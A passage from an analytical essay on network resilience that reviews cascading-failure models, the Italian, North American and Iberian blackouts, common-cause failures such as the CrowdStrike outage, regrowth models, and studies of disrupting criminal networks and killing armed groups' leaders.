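| 12 | 2,210 |
| 14 | 1,130 |
| 15 | 0 |

Losses slow to about 140 pairs in the eighth round and then grow again. An observer might mistake this lull for the end of the worst damage. If 3,500 pairs had failed at the start instead of 4,000, the cascade would have stopped with about 4,600 still working. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that a small repair effort during the slow middle stage might stop the whole cascade.

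Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which protect a single network against random failures, make coupled networks more vulnerable to them. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may fail because its partner in the other is poorly connected. Also, if the average number of links stays the same, a network with a few hubs must have more nodes with very few links, and these are easy to cut off. A very large hub network averaging about 3.6 links per node can survive almost any random loss on its own, but a coupled pair collapses after losing about 25 percent of nodes. Two random networks with the same average could lose about 31 percent.

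### Adding real power flows

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, objected that failures in power grids don't simply spread from one line to its neighbors. When a line fails, its electricity shifts to the remaining parallel routes. The next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away, and the lines nearby may keep working.

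They also pointed out that, in the model, a failure of the communications network takes down power stations, but a working network brings no benefit. In a real grid, a control center uses communications to notice that a line is overloaded and to cut generation or demand before the line fails.

To test how much this matters, the researchers used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and attached a communications network with a similar layout. They simulated 1,000 random failures, each removing 5 percent of the nodes, and varied the share of grid nodes that had a communications link. Once per simulated minute, a control center ordered cuts to relieve the overloads it could see.

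In one version, batteries kept the communications network running even when the grid failed. In another, communications nodes could fail when their local power supply was reduced. More coupling made the grid safer in both. It made the grid less safe only in a third version, where losing a communications node immediately disconnected the generators and customers at the same location. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic because engineers design power systems to prevent such disconnections.

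So coupling is dangerous mainly when failures can cross in both directions and nothing, such as a battery, stops them. A grid can still be fragile on its own. In the same study, the Polish grid alone was more fragile when the model included power flows than a simple model of failures spreading between neighbors had suggested.

The Polish grid also shows that the 2.4554 threshold doesn't apply directly to a real country. The grid works with an average of about 2.4 links per node, although according to the formula, two random networks that sparse would have no working part even before anything failed. The review by Valdez and colleagues, including Buldyrev, cautions that such models show what kinds of behavior are possible but don't make precise predictions about a particular system.

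Parandehgheibi and Modiano applied their own model to a map of Italy's power and control networks. They found the system robust to total failure, because many nodes would have to fail at once. Substations and routers that supported each other formed short, mostly separate loops, so a failure in one loop had little effect on the others. But some parts of the network were very vulnerable, and a few failures could black out a considerable area. The model left out power flows, and they had to guess at the dependencies, assuming that each substation took instructions from the nearest router and each router drew power from the nearest substation. Still, the result suggests that a single score for a whole country can mislead, because a region can fail completely without the whole country failing.

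### Italy and North America in 2003

The usual real-world example of the model is the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003 and affected 55 million people. Parandehgheibi and Modiano repeat an account by Vittorio Rosato and colleagues in which grid failures cut power to communications switches, which left substations without control and caused them to fail too.

The official inquiry by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, gave a different explanation in 2004. Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity that night. At 03:01 a heavily loaded line in Switzerland arced to a tree and disconnected, which overloaded a second Swiss line. Ten minutes later the Swiss coordinators telephoned the Italian control room to ask for a cut in imports, but the cut was too small. At 03:25 the second line also arced to a tree and disconnected, and the remaining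 lines into Italy disconnected within seconds. Italy was now short of power, so automatic equipment disconnected customers to restore the balance. But many power stations disconnected too, and about two and a half minutes later the mainland and Sicily were dark. Northern Italy had power again that morning, most of the rest of the mainland by late afternoon, and Sicily in the evening, about 18 hours after the collapse.

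UCTE listed the main causes as overloaded lines, a slow response, trees too close to the lines, and instability inside Italy after the separation, but not a breakdown in communications. The timing also makes Rosato's account doubtful as an explanation of the collapse, since a typical backup battery lasts much longer than two and a half minutes. Loss of communications could have slowed the recovery, because by then the batteries had had hours to run down. The Italian blackout is good evidence that a power failure can disable communications, but weak evidence that the loss of communications then brought down the grid.

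In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, an information failure helped a power failure spread. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated it, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14 without the operators knowing. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. With working alarms, the operators would have had time to cut demand around Cleveland. Instead, the load moved to smaller lines until those failed as well.

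At 16:06 another major line disconnected, and after that nobody could have stopped the cascade by hand. It spread through Michigan, Ontario and New York and was over by about 16:13. More than 500 generating units had shut down, and some 50 million people had lost power. New York City had all its power back after about 29 hours. Some parts of the United States waited four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

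A software fault, not a loss of power, disabled the FirstEnergy alarms, so this wasn't the two-way cascade that Buldyrev and colleagues modeled. The loss of the alarms fits Korkali and colleagues' point that cascades are harder to stop without information.

### Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout cut power to nearly 60 million people. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

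Voltage tends to rise on lines that carry little power. To hold it down, a grid needs equipment that absorbs reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Power stations absorb much of it. If they disconnect, the voltage rises unless other equipment absorbs it instead.

Just after noon, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain, among other steps. As Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* recounts, these steps worked, but they also raised the voltage. The rest took less than two minutes:

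| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
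| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops and the Iberian grid collapses |

Spain was using 25,638 MW at the time, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), so the Granada transformer carried only about 1.4 percent of demand. All three events together came to about 8 percent.

The losses grew because each one made the next more likely. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, the voltage rose, and protective devices disconnected other plants. Some devices acted sooner than the rules allowed, and the trade site Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators could hold the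 voltage down by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, but only by hand. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The grid's automatic defenses did not help. They disconnected customers, which is the right response to a power shortage, but doing so also reduces the power a line carries, which tends to raise its voltage.

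ENTSO-E's panel named no single cause for the blackout. The causes, which Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote as a "perfect storm of multiple factors," included the plants' fixed settings, their protective devices, the hand-operated coils, and a Spanish voltage limit very close to the level at which plants disconnect. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects some commentators' claim that Spain's reliance on renewable energy was to blame. It also rejects the idea that the grid lacked inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators.

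This matters for step 3 of the argument against paralysis, because most of Spain's electricity was coming from wind and solar plants spread across many provinces, not from a central hub. The plants still failed together because they were all exposed to the same rise in voltage and many had settings that made them respond to it in the same unhelpful way. Counting links would not have revealed this weakness. Neither would the power-flow model Korkali and colleagues used, which assumes voltage stays at its normal level and ignores reactive power.

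### Telephones and trains

Mobile service continued for a while in many places, then increasingly failed. Some masts have batteries or generators and others have neither. According to the local news site Madrid Secreto, the batteries last only a few hours and the generators need fuel. Millions of people also tried to call their families at once, which overloaded the masts that still had power.

The internet held up somewhat better. In Madrid, data traffic fell 57 percent, from 588 to 252 gigabits per second, according to Ekos Negocios' *Las cifras que muestran la extraordinaria magnitud del apagón eléctrico*. Data centers were among the sites that could keep running, but they were of little use to people whose home routers had no electricity.

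The blackout stopped 116 medium- and long-distance trains, affecting 30,000 to 35,000 people, according to 10minhotel's *España intenta recuperarse tras un apagón histórico* (2025). Seven hours later, crews still had 26 trains to evacuate, 22 of them on the lines from Madrid to Seville and Barcelona. Some passengers spent the night in stations and sports halls. The blackout also disrupted traffic lights and air traffic.

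Phones and trains failed because the power had failed, and ENTSO-E doesn't list a communications failure among the causes of the blackout. The grid collapsed before most backup batteries came into use, so longer-lasting backup power at phone masts wouldn't have prevented the blackout, but it would have helped people get through it. The Spanish government has since drafted a decree on keeping telecommunications running in emergencies, which CNMC (2026), the Spanish competition regulator, reviewed in March 2026.

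### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations can't restart on their own because their pumps, control rooms and cooling systems need electricity first. CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025) puts the requirement at about 10 percent of rated output for a nuclear plant and 5 to 10 percent for a gas plant that also uses steam turbines.

Restarting a grid without outside power is called a black start. Engineers begin with a station that can start on its own, usually a hydroelectric plant or one with diesel generators. They use it to energize a line and connect enough customers to balance its output. This creates a small working grid, called an island, which they use to restart other power stations. As islands grow, engineers match their frequencies and join them. They have to add generation and demand gradually, because too much of either at once can shut an island down again.

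Because the French grid was still running, Spain could use it as well as black starts to restore power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says the connection with France restored power to the first substation, at Hernani in the Basque Country, at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues found in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (2025) that France eventually supplied up to 2,000 MW and Morocco 900 MW.

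Spanish operators built islands around hydroelectric plants and had eight running by 15:30. Portugal relied mainly on two stations, a hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode and a 990 MW gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro. The gas plant managed a black start despite its size. It exists only as a reserve and doesn't sell electricity on the market.

During restoration, some black-start units failed, the first attempts to start some electrical islands didn't succeed, and several lines disconnected repeatedly. The four Spanish nuclear reactors that had been running could not help restore power, and emergency generators had to run their cooling systems.

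By 22:00, Spain had restored 421 of its 680 substations, enough to meet 43 percent of expected demand, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 Spanish time, about 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's was back at 04:00. The common figure of 16 hours measures the time it took to restore the substations on Spain's main grid. Red Eléctrica reported 99.95 percent of demand restored by 07:00, more than 18 hours after the collapse.

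### What a longer outage would test

The Iberian grid recovered quickly in part because its equipment still worked. Protective devices disconnect plants and lines to save them from damage. These devices helped spread the blackout, but they also meant that operators could switch the grid back on instead of having to rebuild it. If transformers had burned out across the country, recovery would have taken longer than the sixteen hours it did.

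Power from France also helped Spain recover. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, France had power to send because the rest of the European grid separated from Spain automatically and safely. If the failure had spread across the continent, every country would have had to restart from its own black-start plants, and some of those in Spain failed. ENTSO-E's panel recommended improving black-start capability, testing and communication during restoration.

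Trained staff were at work in all three countries' control rooms, with restoration plans ready and working phone lines between them, and nobody was trying to stop them. Warden's parallel attack depends on doing damage faster than the defender can repair it. In Iberia the damage took about 90 seconds, and the operators then had the rest of the day and night to make repairs, with no new damage except equipment faults. Italy and North America recovered under the same conditions. These blackouts therefore show how fast a grid can restart after an accident, which is probably close to the fastest it could restart after an attack.

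In a longer outage, stocks of fuel and battery charge would matter more than network structure. Phone masts and substations rely on batteries for backup power, while hospitals and nuclear plants rely on diesel generators. Diesel has to come by road from depots and filling stations whose pumps need electricity. Water companies also need power for their pumps, and Cleveland had water supply problems on the first day of the 2003 blackout.

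The two-way dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues described could also become more important the longer a blackout lasts. During the first minutes, batteries keep communications going, so a grid failure can't quickly disrupt communications and cause further damage to the grid. After a few days without fuel, repair crews might be unable to coordinate a black start, and the lack of power would then keep communications down. The model may thus better explain why a long blackout would be hard to end than how a short one begins. The three blackouts don't provide a test of this, because even the slowest recovery took days rather than weeks, and undamaged neighboring grids were available to help.

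## Spare parts and regrowth as two sources of resilience

Redundancy is a stock of spares, such as a phone mast's backup batteries, that can be used up. Regenerative capacity is the rate at which a system can make new units or connections after damage, such as five repairs a week. A repair crew can keep working for as long as it has parts, food and somewhere to sleep. Step 4 of the argument against paralysis, that distributed networks replace what they lose, is a claim about this rate.

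Suppose the courier firm's nine riders share three spare motorbikes. The firm can lose three bikes without missing a delivery, whether it loses them in one night or over ten years, but a fourth loss leaves a rider without a bike. Now suppose it has no spares but employs a mechanic who can rebuild one bike a week. It can then keep operating indefinitely with a crash every ten days. With two crashes a week, it will run out of bikes in about nine weeks, and a garage fire that destroyed all the bikes would halt deliveries overnight.

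Spares can work immediately, whereas regrowth takes time. When a cascade lasts 90 seconds, as it did in Spain and Portugal, only equipment that is already running can stop it.

Researchers often use "resilience" for both spare parts and regrowth. *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* (2020), a study of the Sicilian Mafia, defines it as the capacity to absorb disruption and the capacity to change structure and strategy under pressure. But a group can have one capacity without the other. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* cites comparative research in which Mafia-type networks broke up more easily under targeted attacks than decentralized or ideological ones, but often recovered faster.

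### Why identical spares fail together

Suppose a hospital has three emergency generators, each with a 0.1 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each generator's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as water in the shared fuel tank. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several units assumed to be independent. The probability of such a failure is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The other 95 percent of failures are independent, and the chance that all three generators fail independently is about 0.095³, or 0.0009. The total is about 0.006, which is six times the original estimate.

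Buying more generators of the same kind hardly helps:

| Identical generators | All fail, if independent | All fail, with 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 in 10,000 | 140 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 10 in 10,000 | 59 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 51 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 in 10,000 | 50 in 10,000 |

However many identical generators the hospital buys, the risk stays above 50 in 10,000, because water in the tank stops them all. If it keeps three power sources but makes them different, such as a diesel generator, a gas generator and a bank of batteries, the common-cause share might fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. The risk would then be about 20 in 10,000.

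The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 is a real example. The American security company sent a routine update to its Falcon software on Windows computers around the world. The update contained rules that required 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers had crashed. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

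Each machine received the same file and crashed independently, so a backup computer was no use if it also ran Falcon on Windows. Computers running CrowdStrike's software on Mac or Linux kept working because the file was only for Windows. An airline could have switched to a backup system on Linux, whereas even ten Windows backups might all have crashed along with the main machine. Nottingham had identified the same weakness in cloud providers, whose many spare machines generally run the same code.

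Diverse designs are harder to maintain, because staff have to look after each one and can't swap parts between them. Identical machines are also easier to repair. Once technicians knew which file to delete, the same instructions worked almost everywhere, although someone often had to visit each computer. CrowdStrike reported six days later that over 97 percent of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

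The 5 percent figure covers only common causes that occur by accident. An attacker can deliberately put water in the tank to make all three generators fail, which makes the problem worse.

### When removal outpaces regrowth

A standard equation from population biology shows how regrowth can fail:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

N is the number of units, such as fish in a lake or members of a gang, and K is the largest number the surroundings can support. The growth rate r is how fast the population grows when it is small, and h is the rate at which an attacker removes units. The left side, dN/dt, is how fast N changes. Growth slows as N approaches K because the unused fraction of capacity, 1 − N/K, approaches zero.

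The population holds steady when growth equals removal. Dividing both by N gives r(1 − N/K) = h, so N = K(1 − h/r). If h is less than r, the population settles at that level. If h is greater than r, removal exceeds growth at every population size, and the population falls to zero.

Take r = 0.5 a year. If h = 0.4, the population settles at 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20 percent of K. If h = 0.6, it dies out. Starting from a full population of 10,000, the equation gives:

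| Years | N when h = 0.4 | N when h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 7,240 | 6,130 |
| 5 | 3,890 | 2,040 |
| 10 | 2,830 | 880 |
| 20 | 2,240 | 250 |
| 50 | 2,010 | 11 |

Only one of the two attackers is winning after five years, though both seem to be. Even at the higher rate, the attacker needs about 74 years to get down to the last member. If he gives up after 20 years, the 250 survivors can grow back to 9,000 in about 12 years.

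The model leaves out learning. Survivors may get better at hiding, which lowers h, or the attacker may get better at finding them, which raises it. Attacks can also change r by angering people into joining or frightening them away.

It also assumes that the attacker always removes the same share of the population. Some attackers can remove only a certain number, whatever the population's size. In the example, growth peaks at 1,250 a year, when the population is 5,000. An attacker who removes 800 a year from a full population will only reduce it to 8,000. One who removes 1,300 a year will eventually wipe it out, and the decline will speed up as those 1,300 become a larger share of the shrinking population. Small populations can also have other problems, such as the last animals being unable to find mates.

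The equation has no term for whether the target has a center. In Step 4, replacement follows from being distributed, but a high r has to be shown case by case.

### Networks that repair themselves

In a network, replacements also need connections. A gang that loses a man with forty contacts and gains a recruit with two returns to its old size but has 38 fewer contacts. Karrer and Ghoshal (2007), in *Preservation of Network Degree Distributions From Non-Uniform Failures*, studied networks that continuously lose and gain nodes. If the two rates are equal, the network stays the same size but could still lose its hubs. They simulated networks of 10,000 nodes through 100,000 rounds of removal and replacement, including attacks aimed at well-connected nodes. The networks kept almost exactly the same distribution of links per node, provided the new nodes had, on average, as many links as the ones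 they replaced.

A network that has already broken up may need few new links to reconnect. In *Disaster Management in Scale-Free Networks*, Rezaei, Sarshar and colleagues started with a 50,000-node network averaging four links per node and deleted every node with more than 50 links. The largest connected group left had only 371 nodes. Each surviving node then tried to link to one other node at random. Only 5 percent of the attempts succeeded, but these roughly 2,500 new links were enough to form a connected group of more than 20,000 nodes. The original network had about 100,000 links.

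This small number of links was enough because the fragments were very unequal in size. A random link is more likely to connect to a large fragment than a small one, so the large fragments soon join up. The calculation resembles the κ test for a giant component, with fragments in place of nodes and their sizes in place of degrees.

But after the network broke up, the survivors needed some way to reach others besides their old neighbors. And the restored network could carry only light traffic until further repairs gave it back its earlier structure.

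Rezaei and colleagues also simulated slow attacks, in which any node that lost a neighbor linked to a new one. Even with three deletions for every ten arrivals, more than 97 percent of nodes stayed in one connected group. Arrivals always outnumbered deletions (h < r in the growth model), and deleted nodes rejoined as newcomers, which makes the result less impressive.

In *Bypass Rewiring and Robustness of Complex Networks*, Park and Hahn (2018) proposed a simpler repair that joins a failed node's links in pairs, so that its neighbors connect directly. An engineer could do this to a dead Internet router by plugging its cables into each other. Their equations show that in a very large random network where every node has an even number of links, the surviving nodes all stay connected, whichever nodes fail. If a node has an odd number of links, one is left unpaired. The method also kept maps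 of the Internet and the western US power grid better connected under attack, and it worked best when an algorithm chose pairs that joined separate fragments.

Bypass rewiring wouldn't have saved the original courier firm. Pairing off the dispatcher's nine riders would have left four pairs and one rider alone, because none of them had any other links. The method also assumes that the links survive the loss of the node. If police arrest the only courier between two resistance cells, neither cell may know how to find the other.

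In *Novel Rewiring Mechanism for Restoration of the Fragmented Social Networks after Attacks*, Kumar, Kumari and Mishra (2025) repaired damaged networks using links the networks already had. They deleted links until a network broke into fragments, then took a link the largest fragment could spare and moved one end of it to another fragment. If there was no link to spare, they added a new one. In a university email network of 1,133 people that had split into nine fragments, three moves reconnected about 80 percent of the people. Once repaired, the network connected everyone with a little over 40 percent of its original links.

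This was easier than recovering from the loss of people, because all 1,133 were still there and the researchers could see the whole network. The repair also used up redundancy. It moved links that had served as spare routes within the largest fragment, which made that fragment easier to break. Because a network can be fully connected and still be fragile, Kumar and colleagues measured how sparse the restored networks were.

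### Replacing people in Dutch criminal networks

Replacing a person in a network requires someone who can do the job, not just a new link. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot tested this on illegal cannabis growing in the Netherlands in *The relative ineffectiveness of criminal network disruption* (2014). According to a summary of the study in Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), they combined Dutch police intelligence from January 2008 to January 2012 with arrest records from the same region. They kept only the people involved in cannabis and identified each person's role in the business. Some roles were common and easy to fill, but others were not, such as the coordinator, the owner of the shop that sold growing equipment, and the specialist who tampered with the electricity supply.

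The researchers then simulated five ways of removing people from the network. Two targeted people in powerful positions, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one chose people at random. The researchers combined these with three rules for how the network might replace the people removed. None of the five strategies disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases it became more efficient. They argue that its members had never needed to organize themselves well until the removals forced them to.

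Arrests may still be useful. The researchers thought that repeated disruption would gradually make the network more visible, so police could identify the replacements and arrest them too. They also found that new networks were easier to disrupt than established ones. Because they built the replacement rules into the simulations, the results show what could happen if members find replacements in those ways, but not how often real groups manage to do so.

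*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) presents a later model, which used police data on 295 people and 603 links between them and reached a different conclusion about visibility. In the model, each person chooses whether to commit crimes and whom to work with. Members gain from contacts whose skills complement their own but lose from being visible to the police. Arresting people with high betweenness, meaning those who connect others, reduced crime only temporarily. Some interventions increased the number of criminals but reduced the links between them, which made the network harder for police to track. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes the typical result as smaller, more specialized groups.

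h depends heavily on whether disruption makes a network more or less visible, since police can't arrest people they can't find. The two models give different results on this, perhaps because they are based on different assumptions about how members respond.

Some evidence of recovery comes from outside the simulations. In 2020, an international police operation against users of an encrypted phone network led to more than 800 arrests. Van Elteren and colleagues point out that the Dutch authorities were soon making huge drug seizures in Rotterdam again and that British drug markets rebounded to record levels. Seizures are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how hard the police look. As with the Colombian cartels, a trade can also recover without the groups that used to run it.

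An attacker can also interfere with regrowth directly. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on an online drug market, using records of 16,847 exchanges among 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked well in large-scale attacks. When the attack could reach only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more buyers and prevented more sales. False signals don't remove any users, so they probably work by making users less willing to trade with strangers.

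### What regrowth needs

Five things have to remain after the damage for a target to regrow:

- Survivors, because growth in the model is r times N, and if N is zero there is no growth.
- Knowledge of how to do the lost units' work. A cannabis network can easily find someone to water plants, but may have trouble finding another electrician.
- Materials, such as spare transformers, food or money.
- Contact, so that survivors can find one another or recruit strangers.
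- Time, because training an electrician takes years and an attacker may return within days.

A total attacker, which can strike every part of a target and keep striking, will eventually exhaust any stock of spares. If a target has 10,000 units and can't make more, an attacker that destroys 800 a year will finish in twelve and a half years. Varying the units may slow the attacker, since it can't destroy them all the same way, but they will still run out.

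Regrowth doesn't run out the way spare parts do. In the example with h = 0.4, once the population has settled at 2,000, the attacker removes 800 members a year and the survivors replace them all. The attacker must continue at that rate forever just to hold the population there. To eliminate it, the attacker must keep h above r until nobody is left, because survivors could rebuild the population if the attacks stopped early.

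The attacker can also win by lowering r. With r = 0.5, a removal rate of 0.3 leaves 40 percent of the population alive indefinitely. If the attacker halves r to 0.25 by cutting off food or communications, the same removal rate drives the population to zero. Strategic paralysis can therefore work against a target that has no center and many survivors, if regrowth depends on a few places. For example, a blacked-out grid can have thousands of undamaged substations and still need one of a handful of black-start plants to restart.

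## What killing leaders has done to armed groups

Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) argues that decapitation works only if a group depends on its leader and has trouble replacing him. Step 2 of the argument against paralysis, that hierarchies concentrate important functions, covers only the first condition.

Several political scientists have compiled statistics on what happened to groups that lost their leaders. Jenna Jordan, Price and Patrick Johnston did the best-known work, and they disagree.

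### Opposite results from similar counts

Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) covered 298 cases of leadership targeting from 1945 to 2004. According to The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011), 53 percent of the terrorist groups that lost a leader this way had collapsed, compared with 70 percent of those that hadn't. On these figures, killing leaders looks counterproductive. Jordan also warned, according to Wilson Quarterly (2010), that the surviving groups may become deadlier because younger and more radical leaders take over.

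Price, a US Army major, compiled his own list of 207 groups that were active between 1970 and 2008. He left out groups too minor to threaten a state, mostly by requiring at least four attacks, one of them deadly. He counted a group as finished if it went two years without an attack. His raw figures point the other way:

| | Ended, among groups that lost a leader | Ended, among other groups |
|---|---|---|
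| Jordan (2009) | 53% | 70% |
| Price (2012) | 71% | 58% |

Neither row measures the effect of losing a leader, because groups that last longer have more chances to lose one. Suppose every group has a 10 percent chance of losing its leader each year, and the loss does no harm. A group that lasts two years has a 19 percent chance of losing its leader, and one that lasts twenty years has an 88 percent chance. Most of the groups that lost leaders would be long-lived, so decapitation would seem to help groups survive. Jordan also compared groups of similar age, which reduces this problem.

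Price used a survival model to estimate the hazard, meaning the chance that a group ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. He found that losing a leader multiplied the hazard by 3.6 to 6.7, depending on whether he assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or permanently.

The effect was smaller for older groups. In one version of the model, Price's formula was

multiplier = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

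where t is time in years, counted from the start of the group. This gives about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty, by which point Price thought there might be no real effect.

The groups that lost their leaders may have been badly run ones that would have collapsed anyway. To check, Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which have little to do with how well a group is run. Their groups were about 2.5 times as likely to end as other groups. That supports his view, but he had fewer than twenty such cases, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

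Only 40 of the 131 groups in Price's list that lost a leader ended within two years. Price thought Jordan's 2009 test, which asked whether a group survived for two years, was too strict. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replied that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it.

Jordan later collected a much larger set of cases, 1,276 from 1970 to 2016, for *Leadership Decapitation* (2019). She again found that losing leaders had no significant effect on how long groups survived. The most active groups became more active afterward.

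Part of the disagreement may come from who counts as a leader. Jordan's data cover 180 groups, according to Texas National Security Review (2021), or about seven cases per group. Price has about one per group because he counted only the top leader or co-leaders. Jordan had argued in her review that such studies should also include senior subordinates. If many of her cases are subordinates, the average effect would be smaller.

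### Comparing successful attempts with failed ones

Governments often target leaders at turning points in a war, when they may already be about to win or lose. The groups they target may therefore differ from the groups they leave alone. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) addresses this by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, because luck often decides which attempts succeed. In 1916, for example, an American team poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa. He reportedly drank at least half of it but became only slightly ill.

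Johnston found 118 attempts on the top leaders of guerrilla movements in 90 campaigns from 1975 to 2003. Forty-six succeeded. The war was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These differences are large, because in an average year such a war has about a 9 percent chance of ending and the government has about a 5 percent chance of winning.

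The gap could also have arisen because failed attempts did harm, perhaps by killing bystanders and angering their relatives. Johnston therefore compared the years with failed attempts and the years with successful ones to similar years in which nobody tried to remove the leader. Failed attempts made almost no difference, so successful ones accounted for nearly the whole gap.

This comparison is the fairest, but luck may not explain every success. Johnston checked that successes and failures came from countries with similar wealth, government and terrain, but he had no measure of how good each government's intelligence was. A government with good informants is more likely both to find a leader and to win the war. Jordan also objects that Johnston's data stop in 2003, so they miss many later killings that did not end the group.

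The researchers also measured different outcomes. Johnston counted a war as over when the violence fell below a certain level, even if the group still existed. Price counted the end of the group, which might come years after the leader's death. The amount of violence is a separate question. Johnston cites Daniel Byman's observation that Israel's targeted killings made attacks by Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, less deadly but more frequent. Jordan attributes four retaliatory bus bombings, which killed more than 50 people, to the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker, so other members could evidently organize bombings too.

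Jordan and Price agree that decapitation does little to groups more than about twenty years old. Johnston found a larger effect in wars that had lasted more than ten years, but he had only 27 observations of such wars and didn't separate the very old groups from the rest. Jordan found that larger groups were harder to break up, while Price found that size made no difference.

Jordan and Price also disagree about religion. Jordan found Islamist groups resilient. In Price's data, religious groups generally lasted longer than nationalist ones, but were almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. He thinks this is because religious leaders do so much to interpret the group's goals. Jordan thinks the beliefs are usually already established in the group or the community around it, so they don't depend on any one leader to explain them.

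### Why offices can outlast leaders

In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), Jordan attributes some groups' survival to bureaucracy and support from the surrounding community. This explanation is the hardest to reconcile with the simple contrast between hierarchies and networks. Community support brings in recruits and resources. *Can al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, describes bureaucracy as an administrative staff, a hierarchy of authority and a system of rules. Older and larger groups are more likely to have these features, which make it easier to choose a new leader.

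A group with ranks and written duties may be harder to disable by killing its leader than a loose group built around one person, even though its obvious leader makes it look like the easier target. He holds an office that still exists after he dies. His successor can find out what the job involves, and everyone else knows whom to obey. The loose group may have nobody with an accepted claim to take over. If the courier firm's dispatcher had kept a list of the riders' numbers and trained a deputy, the firm could have made its deliveries the day after losing her.

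Price argues that terrorist groups are rarely run like this. They have no legal authority over their members, so their leaders rely heavily on charisma. They have to stay secret, which discourages leaders from writing down how things work. Many leaders also fear their own followers and don't want to train a possible rival. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared nobody to replace him, and his capture in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power.

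Price adds that a good manager may still be unable to lead people who joined for a cause. After West German police arrested Andreas Baader, a leader of the Red Army Faction, none of his successors had the same control over the group, though some may have been better organizers.

Jordan replies that Price treats all terrorist groups as alike, so his theory can't explain why some survive. Followers may at first obey one remarkable person, but over time the group can develop rules for them to obey instead. The sociologist Max Weber called this the routinization of charisma. According to Jordan, captured documents show that al-Qaeda in Iraq became partly bureaucratic despite the danger of keeping records.

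Paperwork can give a state the knowledge it needs to destroy a group. Price cites records found at Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007 as an example. In the growth model, bureaucracy can raise r, because the group replaces people faster, but it can also raise h, because the enemy finds the group's members faster.

Johnston's list of successful attempts includes both kinds of group. In Sri Lanka, the communist JVP lost both its revolts after the authorities captured Rohana Wijeweera, who had planned them. Algeria's Armed Islamic Group, or GIA, appears on the list five times, with four of its leaders killed or captured between 1992 and 1994. The group kept replacing them, and it committed its worst massacres of civilians in 1997.

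A group can also look more leaderless than it is. Before American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, many analysts thought al-Qaeda had become a loose movement that no longer depended on him. Files from his house showed that he was still closely involved in planning attacks. Al-Qaeda took about six weeks to name his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, as his successor, and Price doubted that Zawahiri had the charisma for the job. The group survived anyway and gained more affiliates. Its survival fits both Jordan's theory and Price's finding about age, since al-Qaeda was more than twenty years old.

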